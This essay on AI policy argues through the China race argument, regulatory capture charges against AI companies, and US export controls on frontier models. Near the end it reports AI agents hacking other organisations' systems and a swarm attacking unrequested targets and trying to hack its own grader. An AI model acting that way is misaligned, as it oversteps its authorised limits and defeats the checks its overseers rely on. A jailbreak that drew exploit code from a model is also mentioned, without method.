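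- **Loss of control.** An AI system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces could overwhelm those of its makers too. A sudden jump in ability would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a race would draw researchers away from that work.
- **Concentrated power at home.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. The race could therefore end the liberal democracy that it was supposed to protect.

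The United States could avoid the danger of war if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race. The United States could also try to hide the project, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win the race, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two numbers, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival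 will too, so even poor verification would be enough.

That result depends on the assumption that being left behind is only slightly worse than racing. Yet the paper also assumes that a government regards being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If the payoff for being left behind is −50 instead of 0, a country needs to be at least 86% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. An agreement might still be possible, but it would need much better verification.

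A defender of the authoritarian-misuse argument would most likely reject the assumption of a sudden, decisive military advantage. Anthropic does so by denying that the competition has a finish line, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But a lead of a few months matters much less if nothing decisive happens during it.

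Leopold Aschenbrenner can't avoid the problem this way, because he believes superintelligence would be decisive. He would have to deny that China prefers mutual restraint, or that anyone could verify such restraint. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need huge, visible data centres, though they concede that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would make the project harder to detect. He could also doubt the danger of war. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, and attacking a country that already has nuclear weapons would be far riskier. The other two dangers are harder for him to answer because they don't depend on what China does.

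### How bad would an authoritarian lead have to be?

Whether acceleration is worthwhile depends on how much it changes each risk and how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it cuts the chance of an authoritarian lead from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 8%. Because the first risk falls by 10 percentage points and the second rises by 3, acceleration is worthwhile only if an authoritarian lead is more than 0.3 times as bad as losing control, with both measured against a safe democratic lead.

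The break-even point is the rise in one risk divided by the fall in the other, so it is very sensitive to the inputs.

| Illustrative case | Fall in chance of an authoritarian lead | Rise in chance of loss of control | Acceleration pays if an authoritarian lead is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 points | 3 points | 0.3 times as bad |
| China copies most of the gains | 2 points | 3 points | 1.5 times as bad |
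| Government speeds up power and adoption more than research | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 times as bad |
| Labs cut corners on safety | 10 points | 10 points | Equally bad |

The example also treats a democratic lead as safe. If the risk of abuse by a president or a company made such a lead half as bad as an authoritarian one, the break-even point in the original example would rise from 0.3 to 0.46.

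People disagree at least as much about the ratio as about the probabilities. Someone who thinks loss of control means human extinction, and that a Chinese lead would resemble an unpleasant cold war, might put the ratio at 0.05 and reject acceleration in all four cases. Someone who expects a permanent worldwide dictatorship might put it at 0.5 or higher and easily accept acceleration in the original example. Katzke and Futerman give a similar case, in which building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control and holding back carries a 20% risk that China builds it. A government that considers the two outcomes equally bad will build it. They want an agreement with China because it would lower the 20% risk.

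The fall from 20% to 10% is probably the most doubtful number in the original example. American companies sped up a lot between 2025 and the summer of 2026, yet China's lag in the British institute's hacking tests shrank. If acceleration mostly makes both sides faster, the second row of the table is closer to the truth, and the case for acceleration fails unless an authoritarian lead is worse than losing control of AI.

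The same arithmetic applies to regulation. Suppose a testing rule cuts the chance of losing control of AI by one percentage point but slows American labs enough to raise the chance of an authoritarian lead by half a point. The rule is worth having unless an authoritarian lead would be more than twice as bad as loss of control.

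## Who gains from the argument: the charge that it favours established companies

Companies that warn about China usually also want something from their own government, so critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape public rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and design it to suit themselves. He wrote that the benefits they seek from government include subsidies, barriers to new competitors and limits on substitute products.

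In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how such rules win public support. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists backed the ban for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Nobody has to lie in Yandle's account, but the self-interested group often influences the details. In the 1970s, for instance, environmentalists and eastern coal producers both backed a rule that in effect made new American power stations install scrubbers. Many stations could have cut pollution more cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West, but the eastern producers didn't want them to.

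In AI policy, people who fear CCP surveillance are the Baptists and companies that lose customers to Chinese models are the bootleggers. A company's staff can easily be both, so the capture charge is clearest when it leaves out sincerity and consists of three claims: the company cites China to promote a policy, the policy benefits the company, and the public would be better off with a different policy or none. The policy can also be an exemption from rules or a government contract.

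### What each company asks for

Before today's models existed, large technology companies used the argument against antitrust measures meant to limit their power, a clear example of it serving established companies. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, while the House of Representatives was considering bills to restrain large technology companies, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the bills' dangers to national security, according to the AI Now Institute. Former security officials sent a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. The main bills never became law.

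Today the developers of closed models have the most obvious interest in restricting Chinese rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge for access to their best models, and free Chinese models undercut them. Nvidia and 24 other companies, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model, were the first to sign the July 2026 letter against such limits (James 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence had become a news story, and the list eventually reached 235 companies (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). So two of the three companies that stood to gain from limits opposed them, though they gave up little by signing late and under pressure.

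Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and to keep open-weight models legal. Both would increase its sales, because anyone who runs an open model needs chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in spring 2025 after the government blocked its H20 chip. Its position probably won't change soon, since the company has reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

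Meta published its best models as open weights for years, and a group it funds argued against restricting such models. The American Edge Project's *Democratic vs. Authoritarian AI Models*, from December 2024, calls Chinese open models a "Trojan horse" for the CCP's values. The group put the same political questions to three Chinese and three American models, including Meta's Llama. One Chinese model said nobody died at Tiananmen Square, but another listed six ways China helps other countries strengthen authoritarian control, so the censorship was patchy. Anyone can check this evidence by repeating the questions, but the group's remedies are less convincing. One is to avoid export restrictions on American models, which would have suited Meta but would do nothing about censorship in Chinese ones.

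Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and wants few rules for them. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend without limit on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has set up two super PACs of its own. On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and chip controls.

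Palantir and Scale AI want defence contracts. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale's chief executive took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the "AI War". Transformer reports contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and a $249 million deal for Scale, but both figures are ceilings. Palantir's is the most the US Army could spend over ten years under a 2025 agreement that absorbed dozens of existing contracts. Scale's is the limit on an agreement under which agencies could place orders. Both companies now have more competition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually abandoned bans on military use between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships.

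OpenAI cited China most widely, invoking competition with the country in every proposal in its March 2025 submission to the White House. Its case is strongest on data centres, because electricity and permits limit how fast American companies can build. It is weaker on government purchasing, where OpenAI would be one of the sellers.

On copyright, OpenAI argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not. The worry is reasonable, but Congress could address it by letting companies train on copyrighted work and requiring them to pay the authors. OpenAI, which newspapers and authors were suing at the time, asked to train on the work without paying. It also proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that create security risks. Sixteen months later, after releasing its own open-weight models,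 it signed the letter against premature restrictions.

Officials often have ties to these industries as well. Transformer reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and that the White House official Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale. Tarun Chhabra went from the Biden White House to Anthropic. Transformer discloses its own conflict of interest, as its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and paid for research at two institutes that shaped Biden's chip policy.

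### The case against Anthropic

Sacks made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he was still at the White House. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that it was mainly responsible for state laws that were hurting start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing".

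Amodei (2025) replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. California's SB 53, the transparency law that Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

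On SB 53, Amodei has the stronger argument. The law puts duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals, and none on a company with ten employees. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, warning that a "DMV for AI" (named after the American offices that license drivers) would create queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that restaurant chains probably find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited, because opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars.

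Advocates of open models have a different complaint. After the July letter, Amodei wrote in an Anthropic post that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not stop hostile governments. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Masnick (2026) replied in a headline on the technology site Techdirt that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

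That fairly describes what the measures would do to Chinese developers, who need chips and often distil American models. It describes the effect on open models in general less fairly, because an American developer could still buy chips and publish a model that passed the tests. But Anthropic would benefit directly. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which gives Anthropic a commercial injury, as The Next Web observes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly considers the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but argues in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

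The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's September proposals for slowing AI down "all benefit Anthropic". In Karpf's view, the company was already winning the race and wanted the government to require tests that the company already carried out. He also doubts that outside evaluators with desks at AI companies could stay independent, because if they earned a fifth as much as the company's own staff, they would eventually apply for jobs there. This is a good argument for having a government appoint and pay them. The claim that the proposals benefit only Anthropic is weaker, since Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose companies were behind, both responded favourably. Their support fits better with a plan that suits all the current leaders, perhaps at the expense of newcomers.

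The most damaging evidence came from Anthropic itself. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, summarises its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.
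- A federal judge, not an agency, would decide whether to halt the model.
- AI companies could pay the independent evaluators who assessed them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
- The bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company also promised revisions. That didn't satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand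 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, who considered it a very bad sign that the company would offer such terms as a starting point.

The draft's rules were lenient and would have suited every large developer. This counts against Sacks's version of the charge, that Anthropic wants rules so strict that only it can comply. It supports the opposite complaint, that Anthropic talks about catastrophe and then asks for light regulation.

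On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They also say the company has weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible.

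*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's detailed charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The second charge is a matter of record. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead, which is the authoritarian-misuse argument applied to companies. Anthropic's general defence is similarly that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. That defence can justify almost any step that keeps Anthropic in front, so it needs limits that outsiders can enforce, and those in the leaked draft were weak.

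The third charge is partly right. Lansing (2026) likewise notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and endorsed the weaker SB 53, but leaves out that the company viewed SB 1047 more favourably after California's legislators amended it. The signatories disagree about what counts as self-serving regulation. Verdon would presumably object to rules that pause campaigners consider too weak. Some signatories have commercial interests of their own, such as Thomas Wolf, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, has advised Anthropic's rival xAI, though for a token salary.

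### What its positions have cost Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, even though Pete Hegseth had threatened it with a designation that could have driven away every customer that also worked for the Pentagon. The contract itself was small, worth at most about $100 million a year when Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year in late 2025. Because Anthropic knew the risk from the designation when it refused, its refusal is good evidence that it meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and did not only want favours from the government.

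Anthropic also stopped selling to companies under Chinese control in 2025, which Amodei later said had cost it several hundred million dollars. Nobody outside the company can check that figure. The policy had a commercial benefit too, because it made Claude harder for those companies to copy.

The June 2026 restrictions are weaker evidence because Anthropic didn't choose them. Government export controls took its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) traces this to a dispute over how serious a security flaw was. Critics quoted in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) blame the company's own warnings. By a Financial Times count, about five in every 1,000 words Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, roughly eight times OpenAI's rate. If Anthropic meant these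 warnings to win over the government, they had not done so by June.

The company prospered despite this. Its share sale in November raised more than $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A reputation for caution probably helps it attract customers and staff, so even its sacrifices may have benefited it.

### When should a motive lower trust?

A company's claim can be true even if the company profits from it, but the profit motive makes its word weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that tighter chip controls would work. If a company that profits from the controls had a 95% chance of endorsing them if they worked and an 80% chance if they didn't, its endorsement should raise the listener's estimate only to about 34%. If the company instead stood to lose from the controls, and had a 50% chance of endorsing them if they worked and a 5% chance if they didn't,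 its endorsement should raise the estimate to about 81%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a self-interested claim should leave people's estimates roughly unchanged rather than lead them to believe the opposite.

A company's commercial interest is a reason to trust its word less, but not to doubt evidence that others can check. Trust should therefore fall most when the evidence is private, when the company also chooses the remedy, and when its remedies consistently help its business. Anthropic and Nvidia are useful to compare because they disagree about chip sales.

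| | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | Its claims about distillation rely on its own account records, but its chip figures come from outside studies | It knows its customers and orders better than anyone, but outsiders can partly track Huawei's progress |
| Choice of remedy | It drafted its own federal bill | It promoted the open-weights letter and lobbies for freedom to sell |
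| Fit with its business | Chip controls and action on distillation hurt its Chinese rivals, but it gave up Chinese-owned customers and defied the Pentagon | Its main positions would all help it to sell more chips |

Anthropic and Nvidia both do badly when judged on their use of private evidence. Outsiders can't test Chhabra's estimate of what the American lead would be without distillation. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips, and less than a year later prosecutors brought the Supermicro case. Nvidia does worse than Anthropic when judged on how closely its positions fit its business interests, because it has taken no comparably costly position. That is a reason to trust Anthropic's word somewhat more than Nvidia's, but it doesn't settle who is right about chip sales. What happened to the H200 in China is better evidence on that question, and anyone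 can examine it without trusting either company.

Both companies also say that America must stay ahead of China. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because each has a reason to say this in Washington whether or not it believes it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Evidence about the threat itself is more reliable when it comes from sources with no commercial interest in it, such as the Chinese police's purchasing records.

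## Controls on domestic developers justified by a foreign threat

Governments can also gain from warnings about China, because a foreign threat can justify secrecy and executive power over their own companies, researchers and users. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and got OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own, though no law clearly required developers to ask permission. The danger was real, but the government acted largely in secret, and its order to Anthropic restricted far more people than the threat it named could justify.

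In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how this kind of power arises through a process they call securitisation. Someone with authority, usually a political leader, declares that something valuable, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival. The leader asks an audience of voters, legislators or officials to accept measures that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on rights. The attempt fails unless the audience accepts, in which case the government can skip the usual debates and procedures.

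Securitization theory allows that a threat may be real, but Buzan and his co-authors still prefer to keep most issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about them. They also observe that once people have accepted a type of threat, agencies can act on it without making the case each time. American export law works this way. In 2018, Congress gave the Commerce Department broad powers over sensitive technology, and the department can use some of them by sending a company a private letter.

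Critics object that controls on domestic developers are hard to challenge when they are justified by a foreign threat. The evidence is often classified, judges tend to defer to officials on national security, and a company that complains can seem to be helping the enemy.

### From a voluntary framework to a forced withdrawal

Trump began his second term by repealing a Biden order that made frontier labs share safety test results with the government. He saw the order as a threat to innovation and to the American lead over China (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). In April 2026, Anthropic announced how good Mythos was at finding software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed a new executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

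Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets it. They can also choose those partners jointly with the government. Trump added a clause denying that this authorised mandatory licensing. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

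On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

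A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the directive. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to find software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter.

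On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

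Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. A week later the government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

### How far was the threat foreign?

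Trump says little about foreign adversaries in the executive order. He mentions them as thieves of American intellectual property, but the section on frontier models does not name any foreign country, and the section on law enforcement is about criminals.

Lutnick wrote in his letter to Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. But he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

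He had a legal reason to mention China and Russia, whether or not they were officials' main worry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the order. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, which the department had apparently never used before. The second is a power to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for that fear, but it knows of no precedent for restricting every foreigner on such grounds. The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although it had consistently advised since 2009 that using cloud software was not one.

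When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reports in Fortune. That could mean only better protection against hackers, or it could give the government a say in how the model behaves. Outsiders can't tell, because the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are secret. In OpenAI's case, the government made a request instead of issuing an order, so it never had to give a legal reason.

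### A secret framework that exempts Chinese models

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies at a closed meeting. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, outsiders still didn't know in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, the think tank close to the Democratic Party where Conner works, argues that the government's actions since April amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the system de facto and involuntary.

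Secrecy also favours established companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the biggest companies know rules that smaller ones have to guess.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued in September (Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of document, including the text of the framework.

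On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of them is the seven-page framework, which the government withheld under exemptions for classified information, records covered by other secrecy laws, and internal deliberations. Internal deliberations are a strange reason to withhold a finished policy that officials had already presented to companies.

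The framework would test only closed American models with the most advanced hacking capabilities, according to a report by China's state news agency, 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt, according to 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Chinese models therefore face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do, as the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out.

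The exemption is sensible for several reasons. Moonshot would be very unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the National Security Agency, and the best Chinese models were still behind the best American ones at hacking. Export controls on published weights can work only at certain chokepoints (Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Supreme Court rulings also leave the government only a narrow way to regulate such models, according to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. The government could still review open-weight models later if they become much more capable.

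A policy that delays only American models is a poor way to stay ahead of China. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned in June that limits on releases could give Chinese companies a victory.

### The case for acting quickly

A model that can find flaws in every major operating system is a real security concern, and if the government learns of a way around its safeguards, it can't wait for Congress to pass a law. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Private letters also have precedent. The Commerce Department regularly uses them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

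Officials also argue that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime for AI would be out of date within 48 hours of being finished. Some outside experts think the government did too little. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) praises the executive order for creating the basic structure of a workable system but regrets that it isn't mandatory. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

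In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems. These incidents strengthen the case for government testing, but not for treating the problem as a foreign one. They involved no Chinese or Russian spies, and a ban on foreign users would not have prevented any of them.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government has restricted software on these grounds before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a munition. Americans could use it freely at home, but companies needed a licence to export it, and the government generally refused one for mass-market products with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found the key to a message in eight days by trying them on borrowed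 computers.

Officials worried that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would hide their messages from American intelligence, but the export rules also affected Americans. Federal prosecutors investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet, then dropped the case in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government and persuaded a federal judge that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the Clinton administration abandoned most of the controls anyway.

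The 1990s controls most resemble those of June 2026 in their effect on Americans. Netscape had to make a version of its web browser with strong encryption for the United States and one with weak encryption for everyone else. Getting the strong version was enough trouble that many Americans used the weak one. Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from foreigners at all. In both cases, people could get similar capabilities elsewhere, from foreign encryption companies in the 1990s and, by Anthropic's account, from other AI models in 2026.

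But encryption mainly protects people, while a model that finds flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. A control on Fable is also more likely to work than one on PGP, because Anthropic can monitor how people use Fable and switch it off, whereas nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it. Open-weight models are more like PGP, and Bernstein's argument applies better to them than to a company selling access to a model that runs on its own computers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

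The earlier debate over encryption was also more open. Exporters knew roughly what key length the government would accept. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had received classified briefings, concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without using classified information. If a policy that affected code-breaking could be debated that way, a seven-page framework for testing AI probably can be too.

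### Four tests for a pretext

A government can use a real danger as a pretext, for example to punish a company it dislikes. Four features of a control make this harder: published criteria, judicial review, an expiry date, and a close fit between the stated threat and the people restricted. An emergency measure adopted in good faith might lack one or two of these for a few weeks, since officials can't safely disclose a security flaw before it is fixed, but this justification weakens the longer the control lasts.

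The June order had no published criteria, so outsiders could not see whether the government was treating similar companies alike. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, yet it stayed on sale. Many people suspected revenge, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against this, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. However, OpenAI received a request rather than a threat of prosecution. The government could remove much of the suspicion by publishing its rules and keeping only the test questions secret.

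Courts had little chance to check the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on the grounds that the department had exceeded its authority. But the 2018 export law exempts such decisions from the statute under which courts usually review agencies' actions, leaving only narrower challenges. An order that lasts 18 days can also easily end before a judge rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order had gone through no interagency review because none was required (S&P Global (2026)). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export licence applications.

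Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". It ended quickly, which counts in the government's favour. But he reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and he gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the path in the executive order, which makes it hard for them to regard the framework as voluntary.

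The order is weakest on how well it fits the threat. Lutnick named military intelligence services in China and Russia, but the order restricted British hospitals, Canadian lawyers, Anthropic's own foreign engineers and, in practice, every American customer. A narrower ban would miss spies who lie about their nationality, but any ban based on nationality can also miss spies who use an American's account. The filter that Anthropic trained fitted the threat much better, because it blocked the dangerous request regardless of who made it.

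These failures don't prove that the June order was a pretext. Officials were using a new power in a hurry, and they gave it up within three weeks. The framework is harder to excuse, because they had two months to write it and were still withholding it three months later. Conner describes how a president could abuse such secrecy before an election by having the government name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner, refuse the Democrats, and tell nobody. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the president.

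## Slowing down without losing the lead

The authoritarian-misuse argument also limits how much of a slowdown its supporters will accept. People who fear only loss of control can ask for as much delay as safety requires, but those who also fear a Chinese lead want democracies to speed up again before China overtakes them, unless China slows down too. By September 2026 Amodei was proposing a slowdown, although in January he had still thought one was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, as Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*.

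### Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories argued that no company or country could slow development alone, and they didn't ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

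That month OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI temporarily paused its training. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors.

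His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.
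3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

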